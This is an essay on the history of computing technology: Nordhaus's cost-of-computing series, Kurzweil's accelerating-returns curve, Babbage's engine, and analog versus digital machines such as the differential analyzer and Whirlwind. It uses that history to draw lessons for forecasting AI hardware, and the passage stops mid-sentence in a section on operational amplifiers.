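# What Past Changes in Computing Technology Teach Forecasters of AI Hardware

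## Choosing a measure: computing paradigms and computing power

Over four centuries, engineers have built computing hardware from toothed wheels, electric relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and silicon chips, and the amount of calculation a dollar buys has grown by a factor of trillions. Training and running AI models takes enormous numbers of simple arithmetic steps, most of them in matrix multiplication, which multiplies and adds numbers arranged in tables. Anyone who plans around AI therefore wants to know how much computing power people will be able to buy in ten or fifteen years.

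A forecaster of AI hardware must pick a quantity to forecast, extend its past trend, decide whether claimed physical limits will stop the trend, judge whether some new kind of machine will take over, and turn the answers into numbers with a sensible range. History helps because computing has changed its physical basis several times, and we can now check the forecasts people made. But the history looks quite different depending on the measure, so the choice of measure comes first.

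### The technologies in order

A computing paradigm is a family of machines that represent and process numbers in the same physical way. A paradigm shift occurs when one paradigm replaces another for most work. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007) sorted 253 devices into seven stages. His dates for each stage cover only the machines in his data, so some are narrower than the full life of the technology.

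| Stage | Dates | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | to about 1900 | A clerk with pencil and paper |
| Mechanical | about 1623–1945 | Wheels whose positions stand for digits |
| Electromechanical | 1902–1950 | Mechanical parts under electric power |
| Relays | 1939–1944 | Switches that an electromagnet opens and closes |
| Vacuum tubes | 1942–1961 | Electronic switches with no moving parts |
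| Transistors | 1956–1979 | Small solid switches, wired together one by one |
| Microprocessors | 1971–present | A whole processor on one silicon chip |

The stages overlap. Mechanical calculators outlasted relay machines, and tube and transistor computers coexisted for about five years. At any date there is usually an incumbent technology that does most of the computing and at least one challenger proposed to replace it.

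The current computing paradigm is the silicon chip. AI runs mainly on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as the graphics processing unit (GPU). These belong to the same paradigm as the ordinary processor in a laptop, because both represent numbers by switching silicon transistors on and off. In *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (steve.blog, 2024), the investor Steve Jurvetson says Intel lost its lead to the GPU maker NVIDIA about fifteen years earlier. That was a major commercial change within the same paradigm.

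### Speed, price and energy

The basic unit of AI computing is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step on numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Price-performance is computing speed per dollar, adjusted for inflation. Energy per operation is the electrical energy, in joules, that a machine uses for one operation.

An imaginary accelerator performs 10^15 FLOP/s, costs $20,000 and draws 1,000 watts. Its price-performance is 10^15 divided by 20,000, or 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. A watt is a joule per second, so its energy per operation is 1,000 divided by 10^15, or a trillionth of a joule. The two figures can change separately, since cheaper manufacturing improves price-performance without changing energy per operation. A buyer who is short of money cares mostly about price-performance, while one who cannot get a bigger grid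 connection cares mostly about energy per operation.

*The Long Tug of War Between Computing Power and Energy* (New Space Economy, 2026) describes how Jonathan Koomey used decades of hardware data to track computations per joule, the inverse of energy per operation. Most long histories of computing, though, track speed and price.

### How Nordhaus joined the machines into one series

A 1909 adding machine cannot run a modern test program, and people do not buy modern computers mainly to add up ledgers. Nordhaus therefore changed the test as the machines changed and linked the results.

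He assigns a computing power of one to a person with a pencil who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. For machines up to about 1944 he relied on addition time, since almost all commercial machines only added. One of his sources is a 1909 test by the Burroughs company, in which a clerk took nine minutes to add up a column by hand and a minute and a half with the company's machine, which was six times as fast. Where a machine could not multiply, he assumed that its operator multiplied by repeated addition.

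For computers from the war until about 1975 he used a formula that Kenneth Knight published in 1966. Nordhaus gives it as

computing power = 10^6 × (word length − 7) × memory ÷ (calculation time + input-output time)

where word length is the size of the numbers that the machine handles in one go. Knight wanted something closer to real work than addition speed. According to Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers*, he used about 30 characteristics per machine, weighted them to represent typical scientific and commercial jobs, and covered 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and 63 more up to 1967. The formula rewards memory heavily: at equal speed, twice the memory doubles the score. A rival formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec uses the logarithm of memory, so the same doubling adds only a few percent.

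For recent machines, Nordhaus used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programs that testers run and time. One widely used set includes chess, file compression and fluid dynamics. Machines scored on both an old benchmark and a new one make it possible to convert scores between the two. By his measure, the VAX 11-780, a computer whose speed the industry treats as one million instructions per second, is about 150 million times as fast as calculation by hand.

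Chaining tests in this way could let errors accumulate over a trillionfold change, so Nordhaus checked the modern end directly. A colleague timed 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on an ordinary Dell computer. Using these timings, Moravec's formula rated the machine at 4.7 × 10^11 times the power of a person. The chained index gave 4.1 × 10^11, which is very close for such a long chain. The early estimates are less certain. Nordhaus found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considers the data reasonably reliable for only 12, and some estimates for early machines differ by a factor of three.

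### A line with a break in it

Nordhaus found that computing speed grew by roughly 2 to 6 percent a year from manual calculation to the 1930s, about as fast as the economy as a whole. The calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as fast as a skilled clerk. Growth then accelerated sharply. A statistical test for a change in trend put the break at 1944, though the data are not precise enough to distinguish that year from those around it.

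His rates are logarithmic, and large logarithmic rates differ a lot from ordinary percentages. At a logarithmic rate of 69.3 percent a year, a growing quantity doubles every year and a falling cost halves. The table gives his estimates of how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell, with conversions.

| Period | Logarithmic rate of decline, % a year | Ordinary fall, % a year | Years for cost to halve |
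|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | 0.6 | over 100 |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1 | 36 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 35 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3 | 30 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 | 52 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 46 | 1.1 |

The figure for the years before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from no decline at all. (Readers who go to the paper will also find a 1950s cost of $76 per million computations, three times the 1940s cost. The growth rates that Nordhaus derives from the same numbers require about 76 cents, so a minus sign has probably dropped out of an exponent.)

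The break is real, although it falls in the year when Nordhaus switches from addition time to Knight's formula. His own check suggests that the new measure did not produce it, since his index grew at very nearly the same rate as plain addition speed from 1900 to 1978. A trend fitted in 1939 would not have predicted the break.

Speed and cost do not always improve at the same rate, even within this one series. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the median machine's speed grew by only 8 percent a year while the cost of computing fell by 29 percent, probably because personal computers were cheap but not fast. Someone who measured only speed would have reported a slump, even though computing became about ten times cheaper over the decade.

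### Kurzweil's smooth curve

By contrast, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 well-known machines across the twentieth century and saw one continuous curve running through five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, describes only the last of these. He argued that each paradigm slows as it nears its limits and that another takes over in time to keep the overall curve going. By his count, price-performance doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

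Kurzweil also explained the growth by assuming that computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that people add to this knowledge in proportion to the computing power they have. Under these assumptions, computing power grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises, and the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line.

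The two accounts differ widely for the early years. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 multiplies price-performance about ten thousand times, while Nordhaus's fitted rates for the same period give a factor of about twelve. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that Moravec's data are among the sources for a later version of Kurzweil's chart, *The Singularity Is Near*'s *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, and that much of the data in an earlier edition of Nordhaus's study also came from Moravec. So most of the difference must come from how each author handled the records.

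Measures of computing power differ in what they count as cost. Kurzweil divides speed by the price of the machine. Nordhaus also counts labour and operating costs, and his figure for manual computation, $458 per million computations, is the wage for 278 hours of work. Because a desk calculator needs a clerk to operate it, a lower purchase price barely reduces the total cost. Electronic computers removed the clerk from each step, so the cost in Nordhaus's series drops suddenly when they arrive.

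The choice of machines also matters. Kurzweil chose famous machines, while Nordhaus fitted his regression to 235 devices, good and bad. Jurvetson's extension of Kurzweil's chart is more selective still and plots only the frontier. By steve.blog's own account, it leaves out thousands of machines below the line, including everything Intel made in the preceding fifteen years, and its last point is a prediction for 2026 for a chip that had not yet been built. A frontier chart is a reasonable way to show the best computing that money can buy, but a poor guide to what typical buyers get. It also looks smoother because it omits the disappointing machines.

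The starting date also affects the measured rate of growth. Kurzweil's first interval runs from 1910 to 1950, so its single rate averages a slow period with the arrival of electronics. The chart in his *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) starts in 1939 instead, to keep the machines comparable, and shows only the best price-performance achieved. From that date Kurzweil and Nordhaus largely agree, since Nordhaus also finds costs falling by tens of percent a year after the war. The new chart's caption adds that approximations for earlier devices extend the trend back to the 1880s, but this part of the claim is weak. AI Impacts compared several datasets and judged growth before the 1940s small and ambiguous. One dataset showed a tenfold gain every twenty years, while the earlier edition of Nordhaus's data showed a slight loss.

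The dispute affects forecasts, because a single smooth curve fitted through a flat stretch followed by a steep one must bend upward, and extending it predicts further acceleration. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Kurzweil's plot of data since 1900 to reject estimates that price-performance now doubles every two to three years. Nordhaus's post-war growth rates give this reasoning little support. They fell from 45 percent to 22 percent over four decades, then more than tripled, then eased again, whereas steady acceleration should have made them rise throughout.

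### How a measure can mislead

If an adding machine and a computer each add a pair of five-digit numbers in one second, they are equal when measured by addition time, even though the computer can also multiply in four seconds and follow a stored program.

To multiply by 47,382, the operator of the adding machine has to add the other number once for every unit in each digit, 4 + 7 + 3 + 8 + 2 = 24 times, even if shifting from one digit to the next takes no time. Moravec's formula assumes seven additions for every multiplication. On that mix the adding machine averages (7 + 24) ÷ 8, or 3.9 seconds per operation, and the computer, which multiplies in 4 seconds, averages (7 + 4) ÷ 8, or 1.4 seconds. The two machines tied on addition, but the computer is nearly three times as fast on the mix, and this measure still leaves out its ability to work through the night unattended. Nordhaus concedes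 the general point, likening his comparison to one of mice and men on their transport skills alone. He thinks the bias, if anything, understates progress, because no price can be put on tasks that older machines could not do.

FLOP/s has the same weakness. An operation on 8-bit numbers needs far less circuitry than one on 32-bit numbers, and AI models tolerate the less precise format, so a chip's headline speed can jump because its maker quotes it for lower-precision operations. Part of the jump is a real gain for AI users, but that gain can't be repeated many times because there are only so many bits to remove.

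Even well-made benchmarks can show opposite cost trends over the same years. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to processors sold up to 2022. From 2015, the cost of computing fell by about 11 percent a year on a test of how many whole-number jobs a processor completes in a given time, but rose by about 15 percent a year on a test of how fast it finishes one floating-point job. (Their published rates use base-10 logarithms, so a 5 in their tables corresponds to about 12 on Nordhaus's scale.) Chips had gained more processing cores, which speed up many jobs run at once much more than a single job.

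Such differences compound over a long forecast. AI Impacts reports one set of estimates in which instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and FLOP/s per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years. Over fifteen years, the first rate would give a gain of about 480 times and the second about 90 times.

For AI, the better measure is FLOP/s per dollar on matrix multiplication in a fixed number format, tracked alongside energy per operation. Reliable FLOP/s figures do not go back to the mechanical era, so studying the shift to electronics requires a chained series such as Nordhaus's, whose early data are sparse.

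## Extending a trend: what the mechanical era would have predicted

The simplest way to forecast from a measure is extrapolation, which assumes that a past rate of change will continue. A forecaster in 1939 could have extended decades of slow, fairly steady growth, but the forecast would have failed five years later, when the trend broke during the war. What had kept growth so slow helps explain why.

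### How a geared calculator adds

A geared calculator holds each digit of a number as the position of a wheel marked 0 to 9. To add 5 to a wheel that shows 7, the machine turns it five places, past 8, 9, 0 and 1, to 2. As the wheel goes from 9 to 0, it pushes a lever, and the machine must then make an extra movement, called the carry, to turn the wheel on its left by one place.

Adding 73,592 to another number one unit at a time would take 73,592 steps. A machine with a separate wheel for each digit needs ten steps for each digit and one for its carry, or 55 in all. Calculators of the 1870s already turned all their wheels at once, which left carrying as the slow part. When a machine adds 1 to 9,999, the tens wheel cannot move until the units wheel has passed 9, the hundreds wheel cannot move until the tens wheel has, and so on along the row.

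Charles Babbage worked on this problem for his Analytical Engine, a design for a general-purpose calculating machine that took its instructions from punched cards. In *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864), he recalls going through twenty or thirty plans before he gave up on making carries one after another. In his solution, the machine first links every wheel that stands at 9 to its neighbour, so that a carry arriving from the right moves the whole run of 9s together. The addition then took nine units of time and the carrying took one, however long the number. With successive carries, a 50-digit addition could take 59 units, so the new method could be almost six times as fast. Faster carrying could not produce another gain that large, because carrying now took only one unit in ten.

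After that, speed depended on how fast metal parts could safely move. Babbage assumed his parts would move at no more than 40 feet a minute, and expected 60 additions, or one multiplication of two 50-digit numbers, in a minute. To go a thousand times faster, the same parts would have to move at about 200 metres a second and stop at an exact position on every addition. Smaller and lighter parts would help, but hardly by a factor of a thousand.

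In an office, the speed of the operator's hands was another limit. Nordhaus describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo in which the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan took an average of 120 seconds to add 50 numbers, while a Japanese abacus champion took 75. He puts the champion at about four and a half times the speed of hand calculation, so the electric calculator was less than three times as fast as hand calculation. The operator presumably spent most of the 120 seconds pressing keys.

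### Two Victorian forecasts

Babbage had assembled only a small part of the Analytical Engine when he died in 1871. In 1878 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science reported on whether to build the engine and what it would cost. The committee's eight members included the mathematicians Arthur Cayley and William Clifford. Ptak (2019) reprints most of the report as it appeared in *Nature*.

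The members had doubts about building the engine, but they were sure that a working one would be useful. They thought it might begin a new era in computation as decisively as logarithms had in the seventeenth century, and that it would probably repay its cost, whatever that was, if anyone could guarantee success.

In Babbage's published plans, the store, where the engine kept its numbers, had 1,000 columns of 50 wheels each, or 50,000 wheels in total. The "mill", which did the arithmetic, and the cams and cranks that controlled it would add more parts. The committee would have been very surprised by a quotation below £10,000 and not at all surprised by one three or four times as high. Getting the design ready for quotations would cost a considerable sum on top, because most of the surviving drawings were unsuitable for a workshop and the members would not trust a complex design until someone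 had produced suitable ones.

The committee also worried about wear. One main shaft would have had to drive thousands of wheels, though not all at once. To stop small errors of position from corrupting the result, the engine would have pressed the wheels into line with a straight metal edge, adding load and wear. Several existing calculators showed weakness in their driving gears. The committee concluded that the engine was no more than "a theoretical possibility" and, with some reluctance, advised the Association to take no steps towards building it. It suggested that a specialised machine based on part of the design might be worth making, either for multiplication or for solving simultaneous equations.

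Babbage's son Henry replied ten years later in *The Analytical Engine* (1888). He was "well assured that a time will come" when someone would complete such an engine, and he expected it to advance mathematics and other branches of knowledge. He had more than 200 detailed scale drawings and thought a workshop could build the engine from them with modest extra work. A 29-digit mechanism for his father's method of carrying already existed and worked perfectly. But he agreed that a restricted version made practical sense, and he suggested a first machine with perhaps 20 columns of 25 wheels, a hundredth as many wheels as in his father's store. He saw no hope of profit for whoever built it.

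The committee's advice still looks sound. Nobody built the full engine in the decades that followed, and manufacturers produced the better multiplying machine that the committee wanted. *Calculating Machines* (Whipple and Ludgate, 1914) describes the Millionaire, which contained a mechanical multiplication table and could multiply by 7 with one turn of the handle instead of seven additions.

Henry Babbage's forecast was right in the long run. The Harvard Mark I, a calculator that followed a sequence of instructions on punched tape, went into service in 1944, and *Nature* reviewed it under the title "Babbage's Dream Comes True". But the forecast had no date, so it was hard to prove wrong and would have been little use to anyone planning a budget.

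Both forecasts assumed that computing machines would use gears. The committee reasoned entirely about wheels, shafts and drawings, and Henry Babbage expected the engine to improve as guns and warships do, with better designs replacing older ones. Charles Babbage was more open to other methods. Randell (1982), in *From Analytical Engine to Electronic Digital Computer*, quotes an 1864 passage in which he guessed that half a century might pass before anyone else attempted such an engine, and allowed that they might succeed "upon different principles or by simpler means". His timing was close. In 1909 Percy Ludgate, an Irish accountant, published a design for a portable mechanical machine controlled by perforated paper. It did away with Babbage's columns of wheels and repeated addition, but would still have taken several seconds to multiply two 20-digit numbers.

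### Calculators spread without getting much faster

By Nordhaus's count, manufacturers had made about 1,500 calculating devices by 1890. The total reached 8,200 in 1900 and 910,000 in 1920, a hundredfold increase in twenty years. Speed grew much more slowly. The median machine of the late nineteenth century was 6.5 times as fast as a person with a pencil, and the median for 1900–39 was 17.8 times as fast, an increase of 2.4 percent a year. The Burroughs machine that was six times as fast as a clerk in 1909 was typical of what offices were buying.

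The fastest machines did one narrow job. The American engineer Herman Hollerith designed a tabulator that read holes punched in cards to count people in chosen categories. In a government test in 1889 it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, or about one every two seconds, but it could not subtract, multiply or divide.

Later versions could add, and the astronomer Leslie Comrie saw that they could do scientific work. Columbia University's *L.J. Comrie* describes how, at the end of the 1920s, he used hired Hollerith machines at Britain's Nautical Almanac Office to compute the Moon's main motions from 1935 to 2000. The job needed half a million cards with 20 million holes, and punching began six months before the machines arrived. They then added about 100 million figures in seven months, at 20 or 30 a second. (The numbers are consistent: at 25 a second the work takes about 1,100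 hours, or seven months of 37-hour weeks.)

Comrie estimated the cost at under £1,500 by machine, compared with at least £6,000 by hand. The machines added figures perhaps 15 to 40 times as fast as a person, depending on how one counts, but the cost fell only about fourfold because people still had to punch and handle the cards. In 1928 he had judged such equipment too expensive for most scientific calculation.

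Comrie also adapted ordinary accounting machines. Womersley (1946), in *Scientific Computing in Great Britain*, credits him with turning the National accounting machine into a "difference engine", the kind of table-making machine Babbage had tried to build before his more complex Analytical Engine. British research establishments were using fifteen of them by 1946. Office demand had paid for the machine's development, so scientists got it cheaply. These adaptations did not make the underlying mechanism much faster.

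### A forecast made in 1939

Suppose that someone in 1939 had Nordhaus's data and wanted to know how fast machines would be in the mid-1950s. The middle of the period 1900–39 is about 1920, so the forecaster takes the median of 17.8 and extends it 35 years at a logarithmic rate of 2.4 percent:

17.8 × e^(0.024 × 35) ≈ 41

Nordhaus's median for machines of the 1950s is about 118,000, nearly 3,000 times the forecast. A more optimistic forecaster could have started from 100, the top of his range for the best machines before the war, or used 6.2 percent a year, the growth rate between hand calculation and the machines of the late nineteenth century. Either choice would still have produced a forecast far too low.

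| Starting speed (hand calculation = 1) | Growth, % a year | Forecast for 1955 | Actual speed ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.8 | 2.4 | 41 | 2,900 |
| 17.8 | 6.2 | 156 | 760 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 232 | 510 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 876 | 135 |

The threefold uncertainty about some early machines is much too small to matter here. The choice of measure matters more. The cost of a million computations had been falling by 1.1 percent a year from a median of about $92, and extending that trend gives $62 for 1955. The actual cost was about 76 cents, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about 80. The first electronic computers were very fast, but their high prices offset part of the gain in speed.

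Nordhaus's figure for the 1950s is the median of the machines in his dataset, most of which were electronic computers by then. A forecast of 41 may still have been close for an office that wanted another desk calculator. The extrapolation probably described gear-driven machines with human operators fairly well, but it would have been a mistake to treat it as a forecast of computing in general.

### What a forecaster could have known in 1939

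Published expert opinion of the period pointed towards more automation. In his lecture *Instrumental Analysis* (1936), the MIT engineer Vannevar Bush blamed Babbage's failure on how slow and expensive it was to build complex devices in Babbage's day. Mass production had since made intricate machinery cheap and reliable, as the automatic telephone exchange proved, and punched-card users were getting through four billion cards a year. Bush thought a master control could make a set of punched-card machines carry out a whole calculation unaided, and that engineers would soon develop one if there were enough commercial demand. He was right about that, as the Harvard Mark I later showed. For more speed he looked mainly to better ways of storing and reading data on cards, and did not mention electronic arithmetic.

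The evidence that electronics could be fast came from nuclear physics, where researchers had to count particles that arrived too quickly for mechanical meters. They used a "scale-of-two" counter, in which a pair of electronic tubes has two stable states. Each pulse flips the pair, and every second pulse passes on to the next pair. A row of pairs therefore counts in binary and carries from one digit to the next without moving parts. According to the biographical note *Eryl Wynn-Williams*, the physicist Wynn-Williams invented the counter, and James Chadwick used one in the experiments that led him to the neutron in 1932.

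In the 1930s, Lewis's *Improvements to the “scale of two” thyratron counter* reported a circuit that could separate pulses only 0.00015 seconds apart, or 400,000 evenly spaced pulses a minute. *A “Scale-of-two” High-Speed Counter Using Hard Vacuum Triodes* (1937) described a circuit that accurately counted 20,000 randomly timed pulses a minute. Mechanical counters could usually handle fewer than 1,000 a minute. Since a geared calculator adds by counting, a forecaster who knew both calculators and electronic counters could have seen that electronic circuits already performed the calculator's basic step about 400 times faster.

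Multiplying the trend by that ratio gives a rough alternative forecast. Nordhaus's median grows to about 28 by 1939, and 400 times 28 is about 11,000. This is still ten times too low, but much closer than 41. It also depends on engineers being able to remove the human operator and make thousands of tubes work together reliably, which nobody had shown was possible by 1939.

Randell found that Bush started designing an electronic digital computer soon after his lecture. His team at MIT built and demonstrated some of the basic circuits, and an internal report of October 1939 assessed whether a rapid computing machine was feasible. In a March 1940 memorandum, Bush estimated that the machine would multiply two six-digit numbers in about 0.2 seconds, at least 400 times as fast as Nordhaus's person with a pencil. Outsiders could not easily have known about the project, and even historians overlooked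 it for decades.

A well-informed forecaster in 1939 could therefore have kept 41 as the estimate for ordinary calculators and added a separate scenario in which electronic machines were hundreds or thousands of times faster. Any date for their arrival would have been mostly guesswork. Randell believes that the Spanish inventor Leonardo Torres y Quevedo, who demonstrated an electromechanical calculator worked from a typewriter in 1920, could have built a general-purpose machine more than twenty years early if anyone had needed it and paid for it. The MIT project had money from the National Cash Register Company, but it stopped in early 1942 when its leading engineer left to work on the atomic bomb. By then so much work was under way that *1942 Research Report* (1942), a letter written that January to a company's head of engineering, tried to sort out the recent work on electronic counters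 and the confusion about its aims.

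## Spotting a rival: analog machines and the arrival of digital ones

When MIT's digital project stopped in 1942, the university already had a well-known family of analog computing machines. Bush's machines represented a number by a continuous quantity, in this case how far a shaft had turned. Geared calculators, punched-card machines and electronic counters are digital, which means that they count in discrete steps. A forecaster of the 1930s who expected something better than the desk calculator had two candidates, and many experts had good reasons to prefer analog machines.

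### How a wheel and a disc can integrate

Physics often gives the rate at which something changes, such as the speed of an artillery shell. Finding where the shell ends up requires adding up very many small changes, which is called integration. A wheel-and-disc integrator does this by rolling a wheel against a turning disc.

A flat disc turns on its axis, and a small wheel rests on its surface at a distance y from the centre. The further out the wheel sits, the faster the surface moves beneath it. When the disc turns through a small angle dx, the surface under the wheel moves by y × dx, and a wheel of radius a turns through an angle of y × dx ÷ a. If the distance y changes as the disc turns, the wheel's total rotation is

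rotation = (1/a) × ∫ y dx

A wheel of radius 2 cm, held 6 cm from the centre, turns three times for each turn of the disc. If the wheel moves steadily from the centre to 6 cm out over ten turns of the disc, its average distance from the centre is 3 cm and it turns 15 times.

The physicist Lord Kelvin saw in 1876 that connected integrators could solve differential equations, which relate a quantity to its own rates of change. But an integrator's wheel turns only because it grips a disc, and it slips if it has to drive other machinery. Care writes in *A Chronology of Analogue Computing* that Kelvin lacked a torque amplifier, a device that makes one shaft turn in step with another but with more force. Bush got his torque amplifier from an engineer at Bethlehem Steel, and it worked much like a ship's winch.

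Bush completed his differential analyzer at MIT in 1931. It had six integrators along a table-like frame, crossed by shafts that operators could connect in different ways, and it cost about $25,000. Owens, in *Vannevar Bush and the Differential Analyzer* (1986), explains it with one of Bush's own examples, a falling body that meets resistance while gravity varies with its position x:

d²x/dt² + k × dx/dt + g(x) = 0

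Integrating once gives the speed, dx/dt = −∫ (k × dx/dt + g(x)) dt. The operators gave each quantity its own shaft and connected the shafts as follows.

1. One integrator takes the speed and the time, and its wheel turns in proportion to x.
2. The x shaft moves a pointer across a drawn curve of g(x). An operator turns a handle to keep the pointer on the curve, which also turns a shaft for g(x).
3. Gears multiply the speed by k and add g(x).
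4. Another integrator integrates this sum over time. With the sign reversed, its output is the speed, and it drives the input of step 1.

The arrangement works, although it looks circular, because the operators set the starting position and speed by hand, and after that the shafts can only turn together in the way the equation requires. A motor drives the time shaft and a pen draws x against time.

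Setting up a difficult problem could take days. When Lemaître and Vallarta computed the paths of cosmic rays in the Earth's magnetic field, the work took five staff members and eighteen students thirty weeks. Even so, laboratories in at least six countries built copies. The British physicist Douglas Hartree made one from Meccano, a children's construction set, for about £20.

### Why an extra digit is cheap for one machine and expensive for the other

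If the wheel can sit up to 10 cm from the centre of the disc and its position is accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre, the machine can distinguish one part in 10,000, or about four digits. A fifth digit needs parts that hold their position ten times more accurately, and a sixth needs another factor of ten. Slipping, loose gears and the operator's unsteady hand reduce the accuracy further.

A digital machine can add a fifth digit with a fifth wheel made no more accurately than the other four. Each wheel only has to stop nearer to the right position than to any other, and a mechanism such as Babbage's metal edge can then push it exactly into place. An analog machine cannot correct itself like this because every position of the wheel is a valid number. But digital machines introduce a different error by cutting time into short steps, and reducing that error with smaller steps takes more arithmetic.

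Engineers were already arguing about this in 1885, long before electronics. Care quotes a discussion from that year in which Henry Babbage contrasted integrators with arithmetical machines, which he credited with "absolute accuracy". He forecast that all but the simplest integrating instruments would become obsolete as reliable calculating machines became more common, but gave no date, as with his forecast about the Analytical Engine. The engineer Hele Shaw disagreed. He thought the two types did entirely different work, and pointed out that nobody had managed to do continuous integration with trains of ordinary wheelwork. Care judges Babbage right in the long term but notes that Hele Shaw's position prevailed for more than 50 years.

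### The Rockefeller analyzer

Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, visited MIT in November 1932 and was very impressed. Bush said a machine only twice as big could solve the three-body problem, the motion of three bodies that attract one another. The Depression delayed the money, but the foundation gave MIT $10,000 for a design study in 1935 and $85,000 in March 1936 to build a new analyzer over three years.

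Bush promised more precise integrators, electrical connections that would let the machine switch quickly between problems, and a "function unit" that would convert digitally coded functions into continuous signals. The integrators caused few problems. Switching was much harder because the machine had to share its parts among several problems at once, which Owens describes as essentially a software problem. The function unit was still incomplete at the end of the war. Bush also left to run the Carnegie Institution of Washington, and Samuel Caldwell took over.

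Expectations at MIT stayed high. In 1940 Harold Hazen, the head of electrical engineering and a long-time colleague of Bush, expected the new machine to open "a new era in mechanized calculus". Karl Compton, MIT's president, said in 1941 that it would be "one of the great scientific instruments of modern times". Caldwell first demonstrated the unfinished machine that December, two and a half years late. Three months later Compton threatened to suspend the project unless it could support itself by October. It continued, helped by another $25,000 from Weaver.

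The analyzer weighed almost a hundred tons and contained about 2,000 vacuum tubes, several thousand relays and 150 motors. During the war it calculated artillery firing tables and the profiles of radar antennas. Owens considers it the most important computer in the United States at the end of the war, though he concedes that the digital pioneers would disagree. The analyzer calculated trajectories significantly faster than the first relay-based digital machines, the Harvard Mark I and a Bell Laboratories computer. Vahrenkamp (2018), in *Monster Computers vs. Engineering Computing*, reports that one trajectory took two hours on the Mark I and about 12 hours for a person with a desk calculator, so the analyzer must have needed well under two hours.

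MIT kept the analyzer secret until 1945. In March 1950 Caldwell visited Weaver and told him that the machine was "essentially obsolete" and that the programme had become a burden on MIT. They agreed that nobody in 1936 had expected the new field of computing to overtake the project so quickly. The analyzer had been scrapped by 1954.

Hazen and Compton did not specify in their forecasts what the machine would be better at or for how long. If they meant that it would be the best machine for differential equations in the early 1940s, they were about right. As predictions of a new era, their forecasts were wrong within ten years, and some of the contrary evidence was already at MIT. Bush had told Weaver in October 1938 that others had built equipment that did arithmetic at "almost unbelievably high rates". By February 1941, the digital project that Bush had started was taking up most of the research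 at Caldwell's own centre. MIT Technology Review's *Computing Before Silicon* (2000) accuses Bush of a blind spot about digital computing because he refused to fund early projects, including the electronic computer ENIAC. That seems too simple, because Bush had started a digital project himself.

The war also created demand for computers that could do new work, such as processing large volumes of data and controlling equipment in real time. Richard Taylor, who had run the centre during the war, wrote in 1946 that the analyzer suited differential equations but was poor at arithmetic, and that the inertia of its moving parts limited both speed and accuracy. The Rockefeller Foundation gave Caldwell $100,000 to study electronic computers, while the Navy allotted $875,000 in 1945–46 to a different computing project at MIT. Compton returned the $50,000 that Caldwell's group had spent, saying it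 was foolish to use the foundation's money for work the Navy was already paying for on a much larger scale.

### Why Whirlwind changed from analog to digital

The Navy project later called Whirlwind began as an analog one. Captain Luis de Florez wanted a cockpit simulator that could imitate any aircraft, to train crews and to test designs before anyone built them. Jay Forrester, a young engineer at MIT, took charge in late 1944. According to *Project Whirlwind* (Redmond and Smith, 1975), he estimated early on that the computer would have to handle at least 47 equations in 53 variables, not counting the engines.

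By the summer of 1945 he had run into several difficulties. Because a pilot would sit inside the loop, the integrators had to respond as fast as a real aircraft. The signals ranged from tiny changes in level flight to violent ones in sharp manoeuvres, and no known mechanical equipment could cover that range on a single scale. Linkages that represented the data for one aircraft might need trial-and-error adjustment for the next. The wiring would follow the equations of flight so closely that nobody could use this expensive computer for anything else between simulations.

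Many years later, in *Dr. Jay Forrester*, a recollection published by the Concord Free Public Library, Forrester said more generally that noise and uncertainties in analog units make them hard to use in large numbers. Each unit passes its error to the next, and he needed dozens of them.

Perry Crawford, a fellow graduate student, suggested digital methods to Forrester. In a 1942 thesis, Crawford had worked out how electronic arithmetic could direct anti-aircraft guns. When the two talked in September 1945, Crawford thought digital techniques were still too far off to help with the simulator. A month later they discussed two electronic computers under development in Philadelphia, and Forrester became steadily more interested. History of Information's *Jay W. Forrester's Project Whirlwind* dates the switch to a digital design to about November 1945, before any general-purpose electronic digital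 computer was in regular use.

DFupdate's *Project Whirlwind* (2021) lists the benefits the team expected: better reliability and accuracy, lower cost, smaller size, more flexibility, and uses beyond aircraft. These forecasts had a mixed record. In May 1945 MIT had estimated that the whole analog simulator would cost $875,000. Redmond and Smith put spending on Whirlwind at about $5 million in five years, and the computer filled 2,500 square feet, according to the Computer History Museum's *Whirlwind*. The team never built the simulator, but the computer worked by 1951. Flexibility turned out to be the most valuable benefit, because the computer was not tied to one set of equations, so the military could use it for air defence.

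Whirlwind is weak evidence that analog machines could not simulate aircraft. Redmond and Smith say that Forrester's group took a heavy-handed approach to analog design, while Arthur Vance's team at the electronics company RCA was developing amplifiers that later analog computers relied on. *A great disappearing act* (Bissell, 2004) lists an analog flight simulator that the Navy and MIT worked on from 1948 to 1958.

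### Analog computers after 1945

Vance's kind of machine replaced rotating shafts with voltages. Its main component was the operational amplifier, first developed for long-distance telephone lines. Connected to a resistor R and a capacitor C, it integrates, because the capacitor accumulates charge as current flows in:

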